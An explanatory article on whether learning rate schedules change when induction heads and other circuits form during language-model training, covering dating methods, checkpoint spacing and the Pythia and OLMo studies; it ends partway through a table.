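# Learning rate schedules and the timing of circuit formation in neural networks

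## Circuits, abrupt learning and learning rate schedules

A neural network's overall performance mostly improves gradually as training makes many small changes to its weights, but some of its internal mechanisms form much faster. A language model shows no sign of them for a while, and then they start working within a short period of training, which researchers call a phase change. The standard example is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it.

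Every training run also follows a learning rate schedule, a rule that sets how far the weights move at each point of the run. The rate usually climbs from near zero to a peak and then falls. Engineers choose the schedule to keep training stable and reach good final performance, but it could also affect when particular mechanisms appear. If two runs start from the same weights, train on the same text in the same order, and differ only in their schedules, does the same mechanism appear at different times?

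In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two models of this kind, each with 31 million parameters. The learning rate rose to its peak over the first 1,430 weight updates in one run and over the first 715 in the other. At update 715, the second model's learning rate was therefore twice the first's, and from update 1,430 onwards the two rates were equal. A mechanism's formation date is the point in training at which it has appeared according to a stated measure. The same formation date in both runs would be evidence for intrinsic timing, the claim that formation dates depend on the task, the data and the architecture, not on the optimizer's schedule.

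A schedule could also stop the mechanism from forming at all, rather than change when it forms. Or the mechanism could form at the same time in both runs but show in the model's outputs at different times, because other parts of the network have to learn to use it. People tend to call all of these cases "timing", but an experiment that settles one can leave the others open.

The timing of circuit formation matters in practice mostly for forecasting. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that if useful abilities can arrive abruptly, so can dangerous ones. Developers would like to use small runs, or the first part of a large one, to predict roughly when an ability will appear, so that they can test for it then. If the learning rate schedule doesn't affect when circuits form, a formation time from one run carries over to another with the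 same data and architecture. If it does, developers need a rule for converting times between schedules, and a testing timetable copied from an old run may put every test before the change or every test after it. No such forecasts are in routine use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals is retrospective, because researchers analyze the finished mechanism and then look for its precursors in saved copies of the model.

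### Loss, updates and the learning rate

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. Training lowers the loss.

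Training proceeds in updates. For each update the computer takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and steepness of the change in loss. It then moves all the weights at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, u_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ updates, $u_t$ a direction computed from the gradient, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, $u_t$ is the gradient itself. Most of the relevant experiments use Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, then divides the first average by the square root of the second to get $u_t$. The division cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so the size of each weight's update depends mainly on the learning rate.

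Papers report when a circuit forms in either updates or tokens, and the batch size converts one into the other. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 120 billion parameters, gives a batch size of about 25 million tokens, so 5 billion tokens take about 200 updates. The smaller research models that supply much of the evidence on circuit formation use batches of about 2 million tokens, so they need almost 2,400 updates to process the same amount. A circuit therefore could not form after the same number of tokens and also the same number of updates in both set-ups. Some developers also increase the batch size during training, so tokens and updates are not proportional even within a single run.

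### Attention heads and the induction circuit

The models are transformers. A transformer has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text. The hidden state starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds to its numbers. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout turns the hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The attention that position $i$ pays to an earlier position $j$ (or to itself) depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

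$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the hidden state at $i$. So the queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and the values and the output matrix settle what gets copied.

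A circuit is a small set of such components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a subgraph of the network's graph of computations, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. The induction circuit, which needs two heads in different layers, is about the smallest interesting case.

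Suppose a model has read the sequence A B C D A and has to predict the sixth token. B is a good guess because it followed A the first time.

1. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position it attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity forward. At position 2, where the token is B, it writes in the information that the preceding token was A.
2. The head in the later layer is the induction head proper. At position 5 its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the key that matches best is the one at position 2, "preceded by A". The head attends there, copies the token it finds, which is B, and the readout gives B a higher score.

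The induction head can attend to the position of B, rather than the earlier A, only because the first head has already labelled B with its predecessor. Olsson and colleagues note that single-layer transformers therefore do not develop induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, so a model with this circuit can continue a repeated string of random tokens that it never saw in training, which it could not do with a table of common word pairs.

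Barez and colleagues describe how the change appears in a model's predictions. When successive checkpoints are given the sequence A B C A B, the early ones predict from token frequencies and gain nothing from the first occurrence of A B, while later ones predict C. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, this switch came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Small networks that learn arithmetic show a different delayed change, called grokking, in which they fit their training examples early but generalize to new ones only much later.

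### The usual schedules

Nearly all current schedules begin with a linear warmup. Over the first $W$ updates the learning rate rises in a straight line from zero to its peak $\eta_{\max}$:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{t}{W}, \qquad t \le W$$

What comes next varies. The older convention is cosine decay, in which the rate starts to fall as soon as warmup ends and follows half a cosine wave down to a minimum $\eta_{\min}$ at the last update, $T$. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives it in the standard form:

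$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-W)}{T-W}\right), \qquad t > W$$

Warmup-stable-decay holds the rate at its peak instead, up to some update $S$ late in the run, and only then lowers it:

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max} & W < t \le S \\[2pt] \eta_{\max}\, f\!\left(\dfrac{t-S}{T-S}\right) & S < t \le T \end{cases}$$

The function $f$ falls from 1 to a small value. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) lists linear and exponential versions, and describes a multi-step schedule that drops the rate in jumps, for example to about a third of the peak after 80 percent of training and to a tenth after 90 percent. One advantage of warmup-stable-decay is that the run length $T$ doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because the learning rate in the stable phase doesn't depend on it, whereas the cosine formula uses $T$ from the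 first update after warmup.

By 2026 warmup-stable-decay had become the more common choice for large language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, calls it the new standard for large-scale pretraining, and recent technical reports mostly support this. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) warm up over 2,000 updates, stay at a peak of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ (the smaller model) or $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ (the larger) for most of training, and decay to a tenth of the peak along a cosine near the end. Nemotron 3 Super warms up over 200 billion tokens and decays over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the same warmup and decay lengths in a run of 20 trillion tokens. Both sizes in *Olmo 3* (2025) still use a version of the cosine schedule. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers planned a cosine over 5.93 trillion tokens and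 cut it off at 5.5 trillion.

The late decay in learning rate often coincides with other changes. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the decay begins just as the training text switches from general material to a higher-quality selection. If an ability appears at that point, either change could be the cause.

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) finds little agreement on how long warmup should last. It distinguishes developers who use a fixed number of updates from those who use a fixed fraction of the run. The textbook's typical range is 1 to 5 percent of all updates. DeepSeek-V4's 2,000 updates are less than half a percent of its run, while Nemotron's 200 billion tokens are about one percent of a very long run. If induction heads in a Nemotron model formed at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as in the small models of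 2022, they would form while the learning rate was still at 1 to 3 percent of its peak. It seems doubtful that they do, but the arithmetic shows that the same token count can fall under very different training conditions from those in which it was first measured.

The choice between cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules makes little difference to mechanisms that form early, because a cosine is almost flat near its peak. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) relies on this. Its training run followed another model's long cosine schedule for 90,000 updates and then lowered the learning rate to zero, which the paper treats as a constant rate with a decay at the end. Schedules can still differ early on in warmup length and peak learning rate.

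### The Pythia models

Much of the evidence about when circuits form comes from the *Pythia* models, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released to help study how language models develop during training. They trained transformers of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version received the data in the same order.

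The Pythia models share most other training settings too. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and each run lasts 143,000 updates, for a total of just under 300 billion tokens. The optimizer is Adam. The learning rate warms up over about 1,430 updates, one percent of the run, then follows a cosine down to a tenth of its peak. At update 10,000 the rate is still above 99 percent of the peak. For models under a billion parameters, the batch is four to eight times what was standard at the time. The small Pythia models therefore make fewer updates per billion tokens than most models of their size, which matters when comparing the timing of circuit formation with other work.

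One setting, the peak learning rate, does change with model size. The table gives the peak rates that Biderman and colleagues report and the rates that a linear warmup of 1,430 updates implies at update 512, all in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Peak learning rate | Rate at update 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
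| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The peak learning rate falls by a factor of a little over eight from the 70M model to the 12B model. About a third of the way through warmup, the 70M model is already training at a higher rate than any model of 410 million parameters or more reaches at its peak. The 70M and 12B models therefore differ in learning rate as well as size, and the Pythia results alone cannot show whether size or learning rate accounts for a difference in when their circuits form, or for the lack of one.

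The other limit is how often the models were saved. Biderman and colleagues saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, at the start, at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on in powers of two up to 512, and then at every 1,000th update, 154 in all. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* page lists them for download under names such as "step1000", for update 1,000. The checkpoints are close together at the start of training but far apart when induction heads form. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found that induction heads and previous-token heads appeared within the first 0.3 to 2.1 percent of training in Pythia 1B and two other models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia's training, that is roughly update 430 to update 3,000. Only four checkpoints fall in that range, at updates 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and the warmup ends between updates 1,000 and 2,000.

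## How the formation of a circuit is dated

To date a circuit, a researcher picks a quantity that rises when the circuit starts to work, computes it at every saved checkpoint, and applies a rule that selects one point on the resulting curve. A different quantity or rule can give a different date for the same run, and the gap between the dates can be larger than the shift one might expect from changing the learning rate schedule.

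### Measures of an induction head

The usual test text is a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, so a model can predict the second half only by looking back at the first. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses two measures for single heads from Olsson and colleagues and adds two for the whole model.

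The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. For a string of $n$ tokens and its copy, it is

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. With $n = 50$, position 60 repeats the token at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1. Researchers usually report the highest score of any head in the model. In very short texts a head can score well by accident: with only four tokens to attend to, equal attention already gives 0.25, and Aoyama and colleagues calculate that a head would need 0.72 to stand out from chance.

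An attention head can attend to the right place without copying anything useful. To check for useful copying, logit attribution passes the head's output through its output matrix and the readout, which gives the head's direct contribution to each token's score. It then compares the contribution to the correct token's score with the contributions to the scores of the other tokens in the test string. It does not measure the head's effects through later layers.

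Accuracy on repeated sequences ignores the heads and looks at the predictions:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{x}_i = x_i\}$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the token that the model ranks first and $x_i$ the correct one. The last measure is the correct token's average rank among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

These measures all require knowing what the circuit does. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses one that doesn't. The method perturbs the weights of a single head around their current values and estimates the average rise in loss, which serves as a measure of the head's complexity. In a transformer with two attention layers, the complexity curves of heads of the same type had similar shapes over training, and previous-token heads developed in an earlier stage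 than induction heads. The theory behind the estimate assumes that the weights sit at a minimum of the loss, which they probably don't in the middle of training, so the ordering is probably more reliable than the values. The ordering also makes sense, because the induction head needs the previous-token head to label each position with the token before it. The circuit therefore has at least two formation dates, and it can work only from the later one.

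### From a curve to a date

Aoyama and colleagues describe three ways to date a circuit's formation from a curve of the measure over training. The first is to choose a threshold and take the first checkpoint at which the measure exceeds it. The second is to take the point where the curve is steepest. The third, which they use, is to fit three connected straight lines to the initial flat stretch, the rise and the final plateau, and take the first knot, where the flat stretch meets the rise.

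An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Let a prefix-matching score follow an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0.8, with its midpoint at update 2,000:

$$s(t) = \frac{0.8}{1+e^{-(t-2000)/\tau}}$$

The table gives the dates for a fast rise, with $\tau = 250$, and for one half as fast, with $\tau = 500$.

| Dating rule | Fast rise | Slow rise |
|---|---|---|
| First knot of a flat, rising, flat fit | 1,350 | 700 |
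| First crossing of 0.1 | 1,510 | 1,030 |
| Steepest slope | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| First crossing of 0.5 | 2,130 | 2,260 |

For the fast curve alone, the dates range from 1,350 to 2,130. More worryingly, the rules disagree about which column's circuit forms first. If a change of schedule turned the fast curve into the slow one, the circuit would form 650 updates earlier by the knot, at the same time by the steepest slope, and later by a threshold of 0.5. If a schedule moves the whole curve without changing its shape, every rule gives the same shift, so experiments on timing should report the slope along with the date. Aoyama and colleagues do this, and call the two effects shifting and slanting.

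The choice of measure matters as well. In one of their runs, with 125 million parameters, all four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind the others. In other settings the lag looks much longer. They fitted a regression for each measure across 35 models, to predict the first knot from batch size and context length. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, their coefficients give these dates:

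| Measure | Predicted date in updates |
|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 2,900 |
| Logit attribution | 3,200 |
| Average rank of the correct token | 3,400 |
| Accuracy | 9,200 |

The factor of three between attention and accuracy is rough, because it compares two separate fits and the checkpoints are widely spaced. At this batch size, 9,200 updates are about 150 million tokens, and the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 100 million tokens over that stretch. The ratio also changes with batch size and context length. With the values used for the Pythia models, the same regressions put the two dates at about 410 and 450 updates.

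Accuracy lags because it counts a prediction as correct only when the right token ranks first. A model that moves the right token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 has learned nearly everything it needs, but its accuracy is still zero. A poor choice of measure can therefore hide a circuit that has formed. In the runs with the largest batches, of 512 sequences, the average rank improved abruptly, but judging by accuracy on repeated sequences, the model seemed never to have learned the task.

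### Whether the metric creates the jump

According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued more generally in 2023 that many reported jumps in ability come from applying all-or-nothing metrics to performance that improves smoothly. For example, if a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 0.1 percent to 11 percent to 60 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous metrics, most of the jumps became smooth curves.

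Their argument was mainly about models of different sizes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), the reply most relevant to dating circuits, follows models through training instead. It scores two multiple-choice exams by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer and by squared error, and all three scores start to improve once the pretraining loss falls below about the same value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small addition models that differ only in their random seed. The models still fall into separate clusters when scored by their worst loss on any single token, a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the jumps on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, persist under the metrics that were expected to remove them. The 2025 study of small transformers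 also found sudden changes at the same point of training in several continuous measures, including the length of the words the model produced.

All-or-nothing metrics explain some of the abruptness, but probably not all of it. For induction heads, the evidence of a real jump is fairly good, because the prefix-matching score and the average rank also change abruptly and neither has a cutoff. But even a continuous measure can exaggerate how abrupt a change is. Attention weights, for example, depend exponentially on match scores. If one position among 100 has a match score $s$ above the rest, it receives $e^s/(e^s+99)$ of the attention. As $s$ rises steadily from 0 to 2 to 4.6 to 7, that share rises from 1 percent to 7, 50 and 92 percent. The queries and keys could therefore be improving at an even pace while the attention changes abruptly.

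A thresholded metric makes a circuit appear to form later whether or not the jump is real, so the distinction may not matter much for questions about timing.

### Hidden states and the readout

Outputs can also lag because the model hasn't yet learned to express what it computes. He and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". Random guessing between the two verbs would be correct half the time.

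A probe was used to find out whether the hidden state already contains the subject's grammatical number. The probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and it was tested on nouns it hadn't been trained on. The table shows the fraction it classified correctly for each of two Pythia models.

| Model and sentence type | Probe, untrained model | Probe, update 512 | Outputs, update 512 | Outputs, update 2,000 | Outputs, end |
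|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B, simple | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1B, relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

At update 512, the probe could identify whether the subject was singular or plural in the 6.9B model almost every time, while the model's own choices were at chance. The probe must also be tested on an untrained network, because it can score well without the model having learned anything. On a number-comparison task, it scored 0.86 or more in an untrained network, apparently because it could learn a value for each number from the identity of the token.

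The last row covers prompts like "The author that admires the senators", which should continue with "likes", not "like". The 1B model's outputs reach only 0.79 by the end of training, although the probe was perfect at update 512. Anyone who dated this ability from outputs, using a threshold of 0.9, would conclude that it never formed.

The gap is possible because the probe and the model read the hidden state along different directions. If $h$ is the last hidden state and $w_v$ the readout's row for token $v$, then the score of $v$ is $h \cdot w_v$, and the model prefers "are" when $h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$ is positive. The probe can learn whichever direction separates singular from plural, but the model is stuck with the difference between two rows of its readout, which is itself still learning. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the same two vectors at a later checkpoint, the change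 in the score splits into three parts:

$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h'-h)\cdot w_v + h\cdot(w'_v-w_v) + (h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell the three terms apart.

He and colleagues separate changes in the readout from changes in the hidden states by decoding one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout, so that any difference comes from the readout alone. In Pythia 1B, decoding the hidden states from update 256 with the readout from update 1,000, instead of their own, lowers the next-token loss by 1.50, so the readout lags behind the hidden states early in training. The size of the lag is less certain, because only 2 percent of the test text was English, the main language of Pythia's training data. On the English text,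 the best swap lowered the loss by only about 0.05.

The swap gives a less clear-cut result for subject number. None of the other intermediate readouts could extract it from the 6.9B model's hidden states at update 512, and the best scored 0.49. A slow readout can't fully explain that delay, because the hidden states also had to change before any of these readouts could use them. The delay may also have been short. The outputs had improved by the next checkpoint, at update 1,000, but the public checkpoints can't show when between the two updates this happened.

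The readout seriously complicates dating induction heads because the two develop at about the same time. He and colleagues find that the readout of the Pythia models reorganizes most between update 512 and roughly update 1,600, which includes the end of warmup and much of the period in which induction heads appear. If a different schedule changes when accuracy on repeated sequences rises, the cause could be a change in when the heads form or in when the readout does. Logit attribution has the same weakness because it passes the head's output through the readout. The prefix-matching score doesn't involve the readout directly, so it is the better measure of when the mechanism forms. He and colleagues also trained small models with different learning rates for the readout alone, which tests more directly whether the speed at which the readout learns changes the dates.

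### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

Xu dates induction heads by another attention measure, selectivity. The test text contains a pair of random tokens A B and later a second A. Selectivity is a head's attention from the second A to B, divided by what that attention would be if the head spread it evenly. Xu counts a head as an induction head when its selectivity exceeds 50, and measures every head at eight to ten checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

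The study also dates attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. In the two OLMo-family models, induction heads and sinks emerged in separate transitions. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, and half of its heads were sinks by 264 billion, 11.5 times as many tokens. For OLMoE, the figures are 20 billion and 419 billion, a factor of 21.

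Those ratios are much less exact than they look, because each date is the first sampled checkpoint at which the condition held. The next table gives the interval, in billions of tokens, in which each event must have happened.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest public checkpoint after training begins | 0.002 | 2 | 20 |
| At least three induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | before 20 |
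| Half of all heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |

The gap in OLMo could be a factor of 5 to 26. OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so its date of 20 billion tokens is only an upper bound, and its gap is at least a factor of 5 with no upper limit. The order of events is secure in both models, but the dates are too imprecise to show that induction heads form later in OLMoE than in Pythia.

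Pythia's date of about 6 billion tokens also reflects the choice of checkpoints. Xu's main comparison uses no checkpoints between updates 512 and 3,000. In a separate check of the measure's noise level, Xu found a head with a selectivity of 125 at update 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. At least one induction head had therefore formed within about a third of the reported number of tokens.

Xu states that the heads form within about the first 2 percent of training, but this percentage depends on how long training continued afterwards. Six billion tokens are 2 percent of Pythia's run but would be about 0.1 percent of OLMoE's.

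Dating a circuit is also difficult because the heads in it change during training. Xu compared the heads that passed the test at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the selectivity threshold from 30 to 100. OLMo only gained heads, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost some of their strongest early ones. The selectivities of OLMoE's top two early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

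Xu tested whether these heads had left the circuit by setting their outputs to zero and measuring accuracy on the test text. Removing Pythia's fading heads lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points when they first formed, but had no effect at the end, when they had become sinks. Removing one of OLMoE's fading heads still lowered accuracy at the end, though its selectivity had dropped to 1. It had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which apparently also helps with induction.

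The formation date can reasonably mean either when the model first has working induction heads or when it has all the heads in its final circuit. In OLMo, two of the three final heads had appeared by 10 billion tokens, but the third passed the threshold only at the last checkpoint, after 3 trillion tokens. The first meaning is the useful one for questions about learning rate schedules, so a study should screen all the heads at every checkpoint. Tracing only the final heads backwards can miss others that performed induction earlier in training.

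### Checkpoint spacing

Many experiments save checkpoints at powers of two, which covers a long run with few checkpoints. Suppose the checkpoints are at updates 256, 512 and 1,024, and a head is dated to the first checkpoint at which it is above a threshold. Heads that cross the threshold at updates 530 and 1,000 are both dated to 1,024, while heads that cross at updates 500 and 520 are dated to 512 and 1,024.

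When checkpoints are saved at powers of two, finding the same date in two runs rules out only a shift of a factor of two or more. If the dates are one checkpoint apart, the shift could be anywhere from almost none to almost a factor of four. He and colleagues halved the warmup and found that the readout's features peaked at the same checkpoint as before, but they used checkpoints spaced this way and could have missed a moderate shift.

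Fitting a curve helps only partly. A knot can fall between two checkpoints, but its position then depends on the assumption that the measure rose in a straight line, and if the rise was sudden, there may be no checkpoint on the slope at all. Saving checkpoints more often works better. To detect shifts of about 5 percent between updates 256 and 4,096, an experimenter would need checkpoints 5 percent apart, which means just under 60 of them, compared with five at powers of two. This is practical for a small model, but for a finished public model such as OLMoE, someone would have to repeat the start of the training run.

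## The argument that timing is intrinsic

Even a careful measurement of when a circuit forms doesn't explain why it forms then. The claim that timing is "intrinsic" can also mean several things, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

### Four meanings of "intrinsic"

The weakest claim is that no scheduled event triggers a circuit to form. For example, the end of warmup doesn't cause induction heads to appear, and neither does a reduction in weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update. Another claim is that circuits appear in the same order under any schedule. A stronger claim is that a circuit forms after a fixed number of updates or tokens. The last version is that the schedule affects timing only by changing the speed of training. A higher learning rate then makes the circuit form sooner, by an amount that can be calculated from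 the schedule, and the task, data and architecture determine the rest.

The two small models that He and colleagues trained, with warmups of 1,430 and 715 updates, illustrate how the claims differ. Suppose induction heads formed at update 1,000 in the run with the longer warmup.

| Claim | Prediction for the run with the shorter warmup |
|---|---|
| No scheduled event triggers the change | Any date that isn't tied to an event such as the end of warmup |
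| The order is fixed | Any date after the previous-token heads form |
| The date is fixed | Update 1,000 |
| The schedule matters only through training speed | About update 710 |

The figure of 710 assumes that training speed is proportional to the learning rate, so that the circuit forms when the learning rates of all the updates so far add up to a certain total.

In the strict sense, intrinsic timing means that a circuit forms at a fixed date. This contradicts the claim about training speed whenever two schedules differ before the circuit forms, although either claim could reasonably be called intrinsic. Both imply that circuits form in a fixed order. The claim that there is no trigger implies none of the other three, and on its own it is almost no help in predicting when a circuit will form.

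### The phase change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run for each. Some were small models with one to six layers. Half of the small models had only attention layers, and the others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. Another series of six models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

They measured in-context learning, meaning how much the earlier text helps a model predict the later text. Their score compares the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the advantage of the 500th token rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. After the rise, the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at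 position 50, compared with less than 1.2 times before.

The score then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training and was similar across models of very different sizes, except that one-layer models never improved much. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the training loss fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. Olsson and colleagues looked for an outside cause and found no scheduled change in the learning rate, warmup or weight decay that matched the window.

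That is mostly right, but the small models complicate it. Their phase change came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and their warmup lasted for the first 1.5 billion. The learning rate was therefore at two-thirds of its peak and still rising when the change began, and the warmup ended during the change. The weight decay is easier to rule out, because the researchers lowered it at about 5 billion tokens, well after the change. That cut left a slight deviation in every model's loss curve at exactly the same update, as one would expect from a scheduled event.

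The agreement across sizes is also imprecise. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 updates, but the larger series only at powers of two. For all but the two largest models, snapshots therefore fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so the timing could differ by almost a factor of two between models without being noticed. Olsson and colleagues count having only about 15 snapshots per model as a weakness of the evidence from large models.

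They also caution that all the models, apart from those trained on a different dataset, saw the same tokens in the same order. In principle, some unusual stretch of text could have set off the change in every model at once. This is unlikely, because the phase change developed in the same way in the runs on the other dataset, which consisted only of books.

### Moving the date by changing the architecture

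Olsson and colleagues removed the induction head's need for a previous-token head with a small change that they call a smeared key. Each head $h$ gets one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and uses it to mix the key at every position with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C D A, the key at B can now contain information about A without relying on an earlier layer, so a single head can find B by matching on "preceded by A".

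If induction heads produce most of the in-context learning, smearing the keys should let one-layer models go through the phase change, and it might make deeper models do so earlier. A one-layer model with smeared keys did go through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way did not. In two-layer models, which form induction heads even without smeared keys, smearing made the phase change come earlier.

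This controlled experiment shows that architecture affects when the change happens. It is also better evidence against a trigger in the schedule than inspecting the schedule is. If the end of warmup triggered the change, a two-layer model with smeared keys should have changed at the same time as the ordinary one. The experiment can't show whether a different schedule would also have affected the timing, because both models used the same schedule.

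### From no trigger to a fixed date

Olsson and colleagues don't claim that the date is independent of the schedule. They looked for a trigger because they wanted to know whether induction heads cause in-context learning, and a scheduled event could have produced both. But it is easy to build an argument for a fixed date from their results:

1. Induction heads form in about the same window in models of very different sizes.
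2. No scheduled event happens at that point.
3. A change of architecture moves the date while the schedule stays the same.
4. If the schedule set the date, a scheduled event would coincide with it.
5. So the schedule doesn't set the date.

The first three premises are reasonably sound, apart from the reservations about warmup and snapshots. The fourth is false, and the argument fails without it.

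A circuit can form abruptly while the learning rate is steady, yet the learning rate can still affect how long it takes to form. Other factors can also change the timing under the same schedule. If 34 models trained on the same schedule all form a circuit at about the same point, that doesn't show when they would form it on a different schedule.

A learning rate schedule can work in the same way, since even a smooth schedule can set how fast the weights change before the circuit forms. Suppose that doubling the learning rate had made the phase change occur after half as many tokens in every model. The timing would have been just as consistent across models, but at a different token count. Runs that share a schedule therefore can't rule it out as a cause, however many runs there are.

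A defender of intrinsic timing could reply that engineers choose from a fairly narrow range of workable schedules, so the schedule's effect on timing may be too small to matter. That might be true for some pairs of schedules, but only training runs with different schedules can test how large the effect is.

### Three parts that have to form together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a small artificial task to explain how a network can change abruptly when nothing sets the change off. Each training sequence contains a picture of a handwritten character and its label, a second character and its label, and finally one of the two characters again. The model has to give the label of the repeated character. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorize them and has to find the right one earlier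 in the sequence, as an induction head does.

They trained two-layer transformers, with eight attention heads per layer, at a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Accuracy first plateaued at 50 percent, with the model putting about equal weight on the two labels in the sequence. It then rose abruptly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. Because the learning rate was constant, neither the end of warmup nor decay could have triggered the rise. The task is far simpler than language, but this is probably the cleanest evidence that a phase change doesn't require a change in the learning rate.

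To find the cause of the abruptness, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the first update onwards, they replaced the intermediate values in part of the network with those a perfect version of that part would produce, so the rest of the network learned as if that part had already formed. They then looked at how the loss fell.

| Parts clamped to a perfect version | How the loss fell |
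|---|---|
| None | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Abrupt drop, lasting less than 40 percent as long |
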